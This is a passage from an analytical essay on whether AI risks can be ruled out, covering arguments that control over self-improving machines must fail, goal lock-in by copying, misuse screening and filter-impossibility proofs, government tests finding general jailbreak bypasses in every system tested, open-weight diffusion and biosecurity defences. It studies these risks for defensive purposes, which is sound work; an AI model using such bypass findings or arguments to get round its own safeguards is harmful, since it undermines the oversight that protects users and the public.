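Most of the dispute is about the fourth premise. One commenter on *The Control Problem* accepts that the pressure exists but sees no reason it must prevail, and gives the example of people in India, who have refrained from eating cows for thousands of years even though they could use the meat. Ellen answers that a few thousand years is short in evolutionary terms and that cows need almost the same conditions as people. She adds that machines would need almost perfect restraint, since one group that broke the rule could keep growing.

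A commenter on *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* says that small errors need not build up, because engineers already keep failure rates very low in complicated systems by using backups and safety margins, and a more intelligent system should be better at this. Ellen replies that backups work well in aircraft because the software isn't constantly changing. Another defender of the original argument mentions the Boeing airliner that lost a door panel in flight even though Boeing and its regulator both had procedures that should have prevented it.

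That example shows that control sometimes fails, but the premise requires it to fail always and everywhere. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* calls proving this premise "beyond the scope of this post". When a reader asked for a link to the proof, Ellen replied that it was hard to convey and that readers would first need to spend a lot of time on the shape of the argument. That may be true, but for now the premise is a conjecture.

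A power grid's backup controller keeps the frequency within limits without predicting how it will drift. This is a reason to doubt the claim that any guarantee must eventually fail, which relies mainly on the fact that no system can predict all the effects of its actions, because tiny errors can grow, as they do in the weather. A machine civilisation that wanted to keep the Earth habitable would have to hold temperature, oxygen and many other conditions within limits. It might fail, but being unable to predict every detail doesn't by itself mean that it must.

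Ellen's essay claims that nobody can establish an upper limit on the chance that AGI eventually kills everyone, and, more strongly, that this chance approaches certainty. The two claims need separate support. The stronger one means that the yearly hazard rates have an infinite sum. But rates of 1% in the first year, 1/2% in the second, 1/3% in the third and so on also have an infinite sum, and they leave an 81% chance of surviving a billion years. The argument therefore also has to show how quickly the risk accumulates. Landry estimates that extinction would take less than 500 years, because machines can copy code exactly, reproduce in days or months, and reuse functions that people have already built. These are good reasons to expect machines to evolve faster than animals, but they don't show how long extinction would take.

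### Preserving goals by copying them

Selection can only act on differences that copies pass on. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that digital technology could almost eliminate such differences. They think an institution run by AGI, with enough power to defend itself, could keep pursuing the same goals for at least millions of years and plausibly for trillions.

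Human institutions drift partly because people die and their successors understand the founders' aims differently. A digital file does not have to change at all. Suppose an institution stores several copies of a file in different places, and each bit in each copy has a 0.1% chance of flipping in a given year. Once a year, the institution compares the copies and restores each bit to the majority value. With three copies, a bit is lost only if at least two flip in the same year:

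$$3 \times 0.001^2 \approx 3 \text{ in a million}$$

With five copies, the chance of losing a given bit in a year is about 1 in 100 million, and with 21 it is about 3.5 × 10⁻²⁸. A one-gigabyte file has 8 billion bits, so the chance of losing any of them in a trillion years with 21 copies is about 3 in a million.

The hazard rate is still constant, so the file has zero chance of surviving forever. But each extra pair of copies cuts the risk by a factor of more than 250. If the institution started with three copies of a single bit and added two more every century, the yearly risks would add up to a finite total, and the bit would have about a 99.97% chance of lasting forever. This calculation ignores the limits of matter and energy, which would eventually stop anyone from adding copies.

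The calculation also assumes that the copies fail independently. A war, a faulty update to every site, or deliberate tampering could destroy or corrupt every copy, however many there are. In practice, these threats matter far more than random bit flips, so the institution has to be powerful as well as careful.

Under *The Control Problem*, one commenter suggests that an aligned AI could design a successor with enough error correction to stay uncorrupted practically until the end of the universe. Ellen accepts that a system can correct bits reliably, but doubts that this keeps its behaviour the same, because correcting errors at one level reveals little about errors at the next. A perfectly preserved file can produce new behaviour when the world around it changes. Any part that monitors the others also has side effects, which something else has to monitor.

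An institution could reduce this problem by storing a complete working AI along with its written goals. If its current systems seemed to be drifting, it could run the stored one and compare their decisions. *Weak point in most important century lock in* points out that a digital society could use such copies to undo any change. The paper considers stability for billions of years possible if enough of society were digital.

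Rolling back a change also undoes whatever the system learned from it. An institution that wants its AI to keep learning has to decide which changes to keep, but comparing copies shows only that two versions differ, not which is better. A restored AI may also face situations its builders never tested. So the method works best for a system that doesn't need to learn much, while Ellen and Landry's argument is about machinery that has to keep learning to survive. The method could work for the first kind of system, and their argument could still be right about the second.

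The bigger drawback is that copying preserves mistakes as faithfully as everything else. A government that had locked in its laws in 1700, for example, would have preserved slavery. If there is a 90% chance that the stored goals are good and a 99.97% chance that they survive, the chance of a good permanent result is still only about 90%. Adding more copies cannot raise it above 90%, and it makes mistakes harder to correct later because the system treats every departure from the original as damage.

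Ord counts a permanently bad society as an existential catastrophe, even if nobody dies. An institution that ended every other risk by making the wrong values permanent would therefore not have achieved existential security. It could try to make only a few rules permanent, such as a ban on causing mass death, and let people change the rest. But someone would still have to interpret those rules as the world changed, and each new interpretation could introduce a mistake.

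## Whether one provider can stop all misuse of its model

Misuse is easiest to prevent when one company runs a model on its own computers. Users can reach the model only through the company, which can refuse requests, check answers before sending them, close accounts and change its safeguards quickly. A guarantee against misuse would then apply to only one system, but it would still have to hold for everyone who might open an account.

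### The same answer for different people

Much useful knowledge is *dual use*, meaning it serves both harmless and harmful purposes. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) give an everyday example in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*. A woman who expects a colleague to try to make her unhappy may ask a chatbot which tactics to look out for, but the colleague could use the same list as a plan. When they asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 for an answer that would help only a sincere person, it replied that no such answer exists, but it could get close by writing from the target's side. For example, it suggested keeping brief notes and talking to a trusted manager.

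The harm an answer does also depends on what the person asking already knows and can do. Großmann describes a small hacking group that can break into familiar systems but now faces one that runs unfamiliar software. An explanation of that software is routine for the engineer who maintains it and useless to someone who can't hack anything, but it may be all the group still needs to break in. All three could receive the same text, so a company cannot tell how dangerous an answer is just by reading it.

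### Advice that an attacker can read too

A sufficiently clever AI might avoid this problem by finding advice that helps only people with good intentions. Mattsson and colleagues test this idea with a game between a defender and an attacker, in which whatever one gains the other loses. They prove that three conditions cannot all hold:

1. In every game of a broad class, the AI gives the defender enough information to work out her best strategy.
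2. In at least one of those games, the attacker does not get enough information to work out his.
3. The AI cannot tell the two apart, so both can read and understand the same advice.

The proof assumes that the attacker can compute at least as much as the defender. It works because the two best strategies are closely related. Suppose a guard can watch only one of two warehouses, which hold goods worth $3 million and $1 million, and a thief empties whichever one he chooses unless she is there. If she watches the richer warehouse with probability p, her average loss in millions is 3(1 − p) if he goes there and p if he goes to the other. Her best strategy makes the two equal:

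$$3(1-p) = p \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = \tfrac{3}{4}$$

The thief's best strategy, found with a similar equation, is to choose the richer warehouse a quarter of the time. With thousands of options, finding either player's strategy from scratch may take more computation than the players have. But an attacker who knows the defender's best strategy can see which options matter, and then only has to solve a set of linear equations.

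The theorem is less discouraging than it sounds because it concerns who can work out a strategy, not how much harm follows. A guard who follows her best strategy loses $750,000 on average, even if the thief knows that strategy. If she instead watched each warehouse half the time, a thief who knew this would take $1.5 million on average. Public advice can therefore leave a defender much better off. It does not help victims who never consult the AI, and the game does not include them.

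An AI can also choose which facts to reveal. In one of the paper's games, four situations are equally likely. Only the defender's choice matters in two of them, and only the attacker's matters in the other two. Always telling both players the situation leaves the defender's average score at 1/2, the same as with no advice. Revealing it only when her choice matters raises her average to 3/4. A chatbot does something similar if it tells everyone how to recognise poisoning and where to get treatment, but won't discuss how to make poisons.

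However, silence can reveal information. In another game, an AI publicly confirms that a defender is strong whenever this is true, so attackers conclude that any unconfirmed defender is weak. Defenders do worse on average than they would without the AI. Großmann gives a similar example from programming. A model that knows of a secret flaw in a software library may write odd code to avoid it, which reveals where the flaw is.

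### Screening 100 million users

The company can escape the theorem if it learns who is asking. Suppose it has 100 million users, of whom 100 are malicious, and a screen that judges 99.9% of each group correctly. These numbers are invented, and the accuracy is generous for a judgement about people's intentions. The screen makes two kinds of mistake:

$$99{,}999{,}900 \times 0.001 \approx 100{,}000 \text{ innocent users flagged}$$

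$$100 \times 0.001 = 0.1 \text{ malicious users missed, on average}$$

Only about one in 1,000 flagged users is malicious, and there is about a 10% chance that at least one malicious user gets through.

The company can flag more or fewer people by moving the threshold. The table shows the results, assuming that the screen gives each user a score and that the scores of innocent and malicious users follow two bell curves of the same width.

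| Innocent users flagged | Malicious users missed, on average | Chance that at least one gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.8 | 94% |
| 10,000 | 0.7 | 50% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 690,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 2.8 million | 0.001 | 0.1% |

Reducing the chance of a miss from 10% to 1% means flagging almost 600,000 more innocent people. The chance reaches zero only if the company flags everyone. The right threshold depends on the harm and on what happens to flagged users. Flagging 2.8 million people may be acceptable if they only have to answer an extra question before using the model for advanced virology, but not if they lose their accounts.

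The table's figures are also based on only one attempt per malicious user. Someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of getting at least one past a screen that misses 0.1% of them.

A better screen can reduce both kinds of mistake. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) claims this for GPT-6 Astra, a model that can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. According to the company, Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than its predecessor and refuses fewer harmless ones. But OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that the extra safety checks will sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity. OpenAI also uses a stricter threshold for accounts it considers higher risk, so that other users face fewer refusals.

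### Whether filters must fail

Apostol Vassilev of NIST, the US government's standards institute, has tried to prove that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The argument, in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026), adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

The main version of the proof assumes that prompts can be of any length. Vassilev shows that the company's policy must then forbid infinitely many of them, because adding harmless words to a forbidden prompt produces a longer one that is also forbidden. The proof also uses a checker, which accepts a statement only if it can verify a proof of it. For a forbidden prompt x and a large number n, consider the statement

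$$\text{"every program that outputs } x \text{ is longer than } n \text{ bits"}$$

Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt, so the statement is true for infinitely many forbidden prompts. But if n is large enough, the checker can never verify a proof of it for any of them. If it could, a short program could search through all proofs until it found one that the checker accepts, then output the prompt that the proof is about. This program would be about log₂ n bits long plus a constant, which is far less than n, so the proved statement would be false.

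Vassilev's inference that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy does not follow from the proof. The unprovable statement is about how long a program must be to output the prompt, and blocking a prompt does not require knowing that length. For example, a filter that blocks everything needs only one rule and lets no forbidden prompt through. The conclusion might still hold for filters that must let useful prompts through, but the proof does not use that requirement.

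Vassilev also gives a version for real systems, which limit prompt length. This version assumes that there are far fewer rules than forbidden prompts, but one rule can cover any number of prompts.

Even if Vassilev's conclusion is right, it doesn't establish how many prompts get past a model's safeguards or how hard they are to find. Vassilev points out that the proof doesn't include a method for finding them, so defenders can still make their systems harder to attack.

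Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove under standard cryptographic assumptions that for some language models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. The proof uses a specially constructed model and a filter that cannot see inside it, whereas a provider trains its own model and can read its internal activity. The theorem is therefore a good reason not to rely only on an outside filter, especially for a model that somebody else built, but it does not show that every provider's safeguards must fail. Ball and colleagues admit that their construction is contrived, but answer that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked contrived until someone used them. They mention a flaw in a program on the Ethereum network that let an attacker steal over $60 million in 2016.

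### Making misuse cost more than it is worth

One gap in the safeguards is enough to refute an absolute guarantee, but it does not show that misuse will happen. Someone still has to find the gap before the provider closes it, get a correct answer from the model, and manage to use it.

NIST therefore recommends that companies try to make new gaps cost more to find than attackers can afford. It advises them to keep searching for gaps themselves, update their safeguards after each discovery, and prepare to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. An attacker who only wants money will give up even sooner, once

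$$c > s \times G$$

where c is the cost of getting past the safeguards, s is the chance that the crime then succeeds, and G is the profit if it does. A fraudster with a 10% chance of making $20,000 will not spend $5,000 on getting past them. If 100 fraudsters share one method, however, it costs each of them only $50, so the company also has to find and close shared gaps quickly.

This strategy works much less well against people who don't care about profit. A group that wants to kill thousands of people may be willing to spend everything it has, and a state can spend far more.

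Britain's AI Security Institute tested the safeguards against biological misuse on two leading models released six months apart. Testers needed about 40 times as much expert effort to find a general way past the newer model's safeguards, according to the institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as an increase from minutes to several hours.

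That is a large improvement in half a year, but several hours of an expert's time might cost only one or two thousand dollars, which would deter a curious teenager more than a well-funded group. The comparison also covers only two models and one of the most heavily defended subjects. The institute found a general bypass for every system it tested, although it notes that getting a model to answer does not mean the answer is accurate or that a novice could use it.

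Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that in 2026 testers still found such a gap in the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI later reported that, in its own tests of attempts to get prohibited help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, while its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol had refused 59%. The share that got past the model's own refusals therefore fell from 41% to 8.5%. OpenAI has other safeguards behind those refusals, so the overall failure rate should be lower, but 8.5% is still far above the 0.1% in the screening example.

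Safeguards also differ greatly between companies. The institute attributes most of the difference to how much effort and money each company has put into them, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. This is encouraging, because companies with weaker safeguards could do much better by spending more.

### Vetting users who need more

A company can also give most users a restricted model and let vetted users do more. OpenAI did this with Astra. It planned to give a small group of testers access for advanced cybersecurity work first, and then to extend it through Daybreak Blue, a programme for defenders. Mattsson and colleagues discuss such vetting as a way around their theorem, because the AI then has more information about who will receive its advice.

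A second check can unblock most innocent users without letting many more malicious ones through. In the screening example, the company could offer the roughly 100,100 flagged users another check, such as proof of where they work. If this check were also 99.9% accurate and its mistakes were unrelated to the first check's, only about 100 innocent users would remain blocked. The average number of malicious users who got through would rise from 0.1 to 0.2.

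In practice, the mistakes may well be related, because someone who can fool one check is more likely to fool another. A malicious employee of a real security company could pass both without lying. Vetting also works better for some subjects than others. A security researcher can name an employer, but a woman with a hostile colleague has no credential to show. The AI could ask her what has happened, but the colleague could pose as her and invent an answer. Mattsson and colleagues conclude that such questions help only if the AI can check the answers or if imitating a defender is difficult or expensive for attackers.

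### Leaving knowledge out of the model

A model needs less safeguarding if it never learned the dangerous material. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic used a classifier to remove harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data, then trained models from scratch. The models kept their useful abilities, but their accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge, measured above random guessing, fell by 33%. If guessing gives 25%, for example, a fall from 55% to 45% would be a drop of that size.

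In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) filtered dual-use biology out of a model's training data. They found that the model's general abilities did not suffer and that the missing knowledge was hard to restore by further training. This matters especially for open-weight models, which anyone can retrain. In October 2026, the AI Security Institute reported that filtering the training data of open-weight protein models was effective, but that the effect might not survive further training.

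A 33% drop is useful, but most of the measured knowledge remained. Großmann adds that a model with strong scientific knowledge may be able to work out harmful applications that its training data never mentioned. A model that can search the web may also look up what its developers left out. Dual use is also a problem here, because a vaccine researcher may need some of the omitted material, although the company could train a separate model for vetted laboratories.

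### Catching misuse afterwards

OpenAI also looks for misuse in past conversations and acts against the accounts involved. Reading the whole history can catch patterns that no single answer would show. Glukhov and colleagues, cited by Großmann, found that individually safe answers can add up to harmful information, which a filter that judges one answer at a time will miss.

Repeated tries help an attacker get past a screen, but they also help an investigator. If each suspicious request has a 10% chance of drawing attention, independently of the others, the chance of catching someone who makes 50 of them is

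$$1 - 0.9^{50} \approx 99.5\%$$

Detecting misuse from logs works well against a fraud campaign that runs for months, because the provider can close the accounts before most of the damage is done. It can also deter people who fear prison. It works badly when a single answer gives the attacker all the help they need, or when the attacker finishes before anyone reads the logs. If a provider discovers in June that its model helped someone make a pathogen in March, it can tell the police and close the account, but it cannot take back the answer.

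## Whether misuse can be prevented everywhere

Someone who loses their account with one company can open one with a competitor, or download a model and run it without an account. To prevent all misuse, every developer in the world would have to keep dangerous abilities away from every malicious user, or something else would have to stop those users from doing harm.

### Why capabilities spread

Even if the leading companies never make a mistake, other developers will eventually be able to build equally capable systems. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of cheaper chips and better algorithms. The *access effect* is that more people can afford to reach a given level of capability. The *performance effect* is that a developer who keeps spending the same amount reaches a higher level.

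Suppose a model costs $100 million to train today, and the cost of training an equally capable one halves every year. After t years, it is

$$\$100 \text{ million} \times 2^{-t}$$

or about $3 million after five years and $98,000 after ten. Few organisations can spend $100 million on a model, but many small businesses could find $98,000. Meanwhile, a company that still spends $100 million gets about 1,000 times as much for its money. The biggest spenders therefore tend to reach a dangerous ability first, which gives them and governments some time to prepare before it spreads.

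Most people will not have to wait ten years, because they can use a model that someone else has trained. Pilz and colleagues also discuss industrial espionage and the public release of a model's weights.

The research institute Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, based on an index that combines many tests. For cyber tasks, the AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, puts the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page put the gap for cyber tasks at six to seven months.

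The gap depends on what testers measure. The Decoder reports that British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model, on offensive cyber tasks. Kimi K3 set a record for open-weight models but was far behind the leading American models. It also helped with exploits and attacks without refusing.

If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind closed ones, perfect safeguards at every company with a closed model would keep a new cyber ability from the public for only about that long. Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, as Hedlin notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (2026), so the American government could not prevent their release by regulating American companies.

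### Releases that nobody can undo

Anyone who has the file containing a model's weights can copy it. Some models need specialised hardware, but others run on a personal device. If people run a model on their own computers, the developer has no accounts to close or logs to read. The developer can publish a safer version but cannot make anyone switch. Users can also train the model to stop refusing harmful requests.

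Suppose 100,000 people download a model before its developer discovers that it can help make a pathogen. Even if governments get 99.9% of the copies deleted, 100 remain, and any of their owners can share the file again.

The decision to publish therefore matters much more than anything the developer does afterwards. In November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* said that Britain lacked sufficient safeguards for irreversible releases. The committee wants a regulator that can delay or prohibit deployment, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The committee also wants ministers to seek international cooperation on high-risk releases when Britain leads the G20 in 2027.

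Britain needs that cooperation because, as the committee notes, American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models. A British regulator could stop a company in London from publishing weights, but not one in Beijing. Export controls have a similar limit. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that such controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. A government can stop a shipment of chips much more easily than a file that is already on thousands of computers.

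Some developers are setting limits of their own. In December 2026, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a policy with three tiers, which TechNode describes in *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). DeepSeek compares each new model with existing ones in areas such as cyberattacks and biological risks:

- If the model is weaker than the strongest open-weight model, DeepSeek can publish it.
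- If it matches or exceeds that model, DeepSeek must do more analysis, reduce the risks and approve the release.
- If it reaches the global frontier, DeepSeek cannot publish the weights without documented evidence that the model stays well below the company's limits on risk.

DeepSeek must also test the model without the safeguards of its own website, since people who download it will not have them. This is much better than testing only the protected version. But the lowest tier depends on what other developers have already published, so if a careless competitor releases a stronger model, DeepSeek can publish anything weaker. That is reasonable for one company, because its model adds little to what attackers already have, but if every developer followed the same rule, the least careful one would determine what all of them could release.

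### Removing dangerous knowledge before release

A developer who wants to publish a model's weights can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model by filtering its training data. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, which had 6.9 billion parameters, resisted further training on up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text related to biological threats. Safeguards that developers add after the initial training usually fail much sooner.

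That is the best evidence so far that filtering can protect an open-weight model, but the attack was cheap. Training a model of that size on 300 million tokens costs less than $100 and takes roughly a day on one rented AI chip. An attacker would have more trouble collecting the right text and telling whether the retrained model's answers were correct. Someone with a larger budget could train for longer, and only one person has to succeed, because they can publish the retrained model.

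Filtering training data helps most when the information is hard to find elsewhere, because a filtered model can still use whatever someone puts in the prompt. It also works better for biology than for cybersecurity. A developer can leave out papers about particular viruses without making the model worse at most tasks, but a model that is good at finding and fixing software flaws can also find them for an attacker.

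### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would happen if a technology made mass destruction easy. Real nuclear weapons require enriched uranium or plutonium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Governments could not ban glass, metal and batteries, so even if almost everyone refrained, a few people would destroy cities.

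He calls this scenario "easy nukes". His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves what he calls the *semi-anarchic default condition*. This condition has three features:

- **Limited preventive policing:** states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from secretly doing things that almost everyone opposes.
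- **Limited global governance:** states have no reliable way to solve serious problems that require them all to cooperate.
- **Diverse motives:** people want many different things, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom argues that if nuclear weapons were easy to make, the world would need preventive policing that stopped nearly every attack. Every country would need it, because an attacker could work in any country that refused. That might require strong global governance. He also considers limiting technology and changing people's motives, but doubts that either would be enough alone.

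He claims only that nobody should be confident that the hypothesis is false. If it is true, perfect safeguards at today's AI companies would not solve the problem, because a different technology could create the same danger.

### How strong the premises are

Bostrom's best-supported premise is that some people would use such a weapon. In 1995, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed more than a dozen people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway. It had also tried to use biological weapons. The Commons committee notes that the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, has described rogue actors' interest in using AI for biological weapons. If only one person in 10 million wanted to kill as many people as possible, there would be about 800 such people worldwide.

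Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists, but its biological attacks failed, which is a reason to doubt that destruction is already easy. It is plausible that a cheap, devastating technology will eventually appear, since nobody has shown that physics or biology prevents it, but this remains unproven. Our survival of every invention so far is weak evidence about the next one, which may be quite unlike the others.

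The claim that only extreme policing could stop such a technology is weaker. It holds for easy nukes because Bostrom designed the example so that the weapon needs no rare ingredients and has no defence. A real biological attack usually requires special materials and skills, and people can protect themselves with vaccines and clean air. Governments may be able to restrict the materials without watching everyone. If AI made the skills unnecessary and the materials became common, reality would be closer to Bostrom's example.

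Even extreme policing would not be a guarantee. Suppose all 800 people attempted an attack in the same year, and the police stopped each with 99.9% probability, independently of the others. The chance that at least one would succeed is

$$1 - 0.999^{800} \approx 55\%$$

To bring it below 1%, the police would have to miss fewer than about one attempt in 80,000. Perfect misuse prevention requires stopping every attempt, but Bostrom's argument does not, because reducing the number of destroyed cities from hundreds to one might save civilisation.

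### Surveillance as a price of prevention

Bostrom illustrates what the necessary policing might look like with a device that everyone wears around their neck. Software checks the video and audio from the device for suspicious behaviour, and an officer reviews what the software flags. Preventing all misuse of open-weight models could require something similar, because a person can run a small model on a laptop at home.

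Such a system would flag some innocent people, as a company's screen for malicious users would. If it had an error rate of 0.1% a year across the world's 8 billion people, it would wrongly flag about 8 million of them each year, including some scientists with good reasons to handle dangerous viruses.

A government could use the same cameras to find journalists, protesters and rival politicians. Bostrom acknowledges this and considers building the system in advance but switching it on only in an emergency, though he warns that building it creates a risk even if nobody intends to use it. A global system would be especially dangerous because people could not escape to another country and AI might help its rulers keep power for a very long time.

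Ord's definition of existential catastrophe includes a permanently bad society as well as extinction, so it can be used to compare the two risks. Suppose surveillance reduced the chance of extinction this century from 5% to 1%, but created a separate 10% chance of permanent tyranny. The total risk would rise from 5% to about 11%. If the chance of tyranny were only 2%, the total would fall to about 3%. These figures are invented, and nobody has reliable ones. People who fear a cheap weapon more than a permanent tyranny can therefore support surveillance that others reject, even if they agree about everything else.

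For some dangers, governments can monitor large data centres and companies that sell synthetic DNA without watching what everyone does at home. This monitoring will catch fewer attackers than Bostrom's cameras would, but it creates much less risk of tyranny.

### What AI help did for novices

To cause harm with instructions from an AI, a person still has to follow them successfully. Hong and colleagues tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), the largest public randomised trial of its kind. About half of the 153 novices could use AI models, while the others had only the internet. Both groups attempted laboratory tasks similar to those needed to rebuild a virus from its genetic code.

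In the AI group, 5.2% (four people) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% (five people) in the other group. The researchers registered their plan before they saw the results, and independent judges assessed the work, so the result is much more trustworthy than a company's informal test.

However, so few participants succeeded that the results are consistent with AI either roughly doubling the success rate or cutting it sharply. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. For example, 69% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, although that difference may be due to chance. The trial tested novices, so it provides little evidence about what a trained biologist, or a group with years to practise, could do with the same help.

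The models in Hong and colleagues' trial date from mid-2025, and newer ones may help more. But the trial is a good reason not to rely only on written tests. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, says that models first matched its expert baseline on open-ended biology and chemistry questions in 2024 and have since beaten it by up to 60%. The novices in the trial had a model that could answer such questions well, but most still could not finish the laboratory work.

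### Preventing harm without preventing attempts

For someone who tries to attack with an AI's help, the chance of serious harm depends on more than the AI:

$$\Pr(\text{harm}) = \Pr(\text{gets help}) \times \Pr(\text{succeeds} \mid \text{help}) \times \Pr(\text{defences fail} \mid \text{success})$$

Safeguards on models reduce the chance that an attacker gets help from one. If they all failed, every attacker would get help. If 5% of attackers then made a working weapon, and defences failed against 10% of those weapons, each attempt would have a 0.5% chance of causing serious harm. Halving the failure rate of the defences would halve the risk from every model, including those that can't be withdrawn.

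Companies that make synthetic DNA can stop an attack before there is a weapon by comparing each order with known dangerous sequences and checking who the customer is. These checks apply whichever AI the customer used, if any. In 2025, Wittmann and colleagues reported that AI could redesign dangerous proteins so that screening software missed many of them. The software's developers then updated it, but it still missed about 3% of the designs most likely to work. A buyer can also look for a company that does not screen, so the protection is much weaker if screening is voluntary.

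Vaccines work later, after someone has released a pathogen. If each infected person would infect R others in a population with no immunity, an outbreak shrinks once the immune share of the population exceeds

$$1 - \frac{1}{R}$$

If each infected person would infect three others on average in a population with no immunity (R = 3), about two thirds of people must be immune to prevent sustained spread. An attacker who released such a virus where 80% were immune could infect some people but not start a large epidemic. However, an attacker can choose a virus that has no vaccine. Filtering and ventilating indoor air is useful because it works against many airborne diseases, including unknown ones.

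Software developers can remove a weakness completely by fixing it. If a company uses a new model to find a flaw in its software and every user installs the fix, an open-weight model that finds the same flaw six months later won't help an attacker. This is the best argument for giving defenders early access to new models, as OpenAI does.

### Where defence may not keep up

Those six months are enough to update a web browser, which usually installs fixes automatically. They may not be enough for a hospital scanner or the controls of a power station, which may be hard to switch off and whose manufacturers may no longer exist. The Commons committee says that discovering flaws protects services only if people can identify the affected systems and fix them. Publishing a fix can make systems that haven't installed it less safe, because attackers can study the fix to find the flaw.

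Vaccines take longer still. Scientists published the genetic code of the virus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020, and large vaccination programmes began that December. About eleven months is exceptionally fast for a vaccine, but it is longer than the current gap between closed and open-weight models.

Cyber defenders already seem to be under more pressure. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. Some of the increase may come from victims getting better at recognising AI's involvement. Burnham also said that attackers had probably used AI against the government department that pays benefits. The department did not prevent the attack but seems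 to have prevented most of the harm. Officials took services offline as a precaution, payments continued, and there was no evidence that anyone had taken personal data.

Some harm cannot be repaired later. In December 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other American companies urged organisations to adopt stronger encryption immediately, according to *DeepSeek sets limits on open-source models as global AI safety fears intensify* (The News International, 2026). Stronger encryption protects only the files and messages that people encrypt with it. Someone who copied a hospital's records under the old encryption can keep them until someone finds a way to break it, and the hospital can do nothing now to protect those copies.

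## Weaker goals that are difficult but not ruled out

Relaxing a single part of a guarantee can turn a goal that nobody knows how to achieve into ordinary engineering. For example, a hospital cannot guarantee that nobody will ever misuse its patients' records, but it can make sure that one particular program never sends them outside the building.

### Relaxing one part at a time

Suppose a company wants an AI assistant that will never do anything with a customer's email that the customer would object to. Nobody can write that property as a formula. A narrower property is that the assistant never sends a message to anyone outside the customer's contact list. A few lines of ordinary code between the assistant and the mail server can enforce this, and an engineer can prove those lines correct without knowing how the assistant works. The assistant could still send someone on the list a message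 that the customer would object to.

Developers can also *bound the inputs* so that every one can be tested. Suppose an insurer uses a language model to send each claim to one of five departments. Customers fill in the claim form by choosing from three menus with 200, 100 and 50 options, so there are a million possible forms. With the model's randomness switched off, 100 machines that each handle one form a second could try them all in under three hours. A simple program could then confirm that no claim involving an injury went to the department for broken windows. If the insurer added a box for free text, nobody could try every input.

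A *shorter period* helps because it leaves less time for something to go wrong. Suppose a company authorises a coding agent for 30 days at a time, with at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious accident in each period. If it renews the authorisation for ten years, the total risk can reach about 1.2%. Short periods are therefore most useful if the company learns something from each one that makes the next safer.

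The guarantee might instead cover only a *weaker adversary*. If each attempt to trick a chatbot has a 1 in 100,000 chance of working, someone who loses their account after 100 attempts has about a 0.1% chance of success, while someone who gets a million attempts will almost certainly succeed.

Finally, the developer can accept a *nonzero failure rate*. The makers of a medical chatbot could aim for at most one dangerous dose recommendation in 10,000 answers, rather than none. About 30,000 trials without a failure would support the claim that the chatbot meets this target, provided the trials resemble real use.

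Relaxing one part of a guarantee helps only if that part was the obstacle. Allowing a 1% failure rate does not make "this AI is aligned" easier to verify, because nobody has defined "aligned" and so nobody can count the failures. Similarly, limiting the claim "no one will use AI to make a biological weapon" to this year makes it more likely to be true, but nobody could show that it is true, because it still covers every person and every model.

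### What a safety case contains

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that developers of the most capable AI systems be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. It uses "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose an unacceptable risk, so someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

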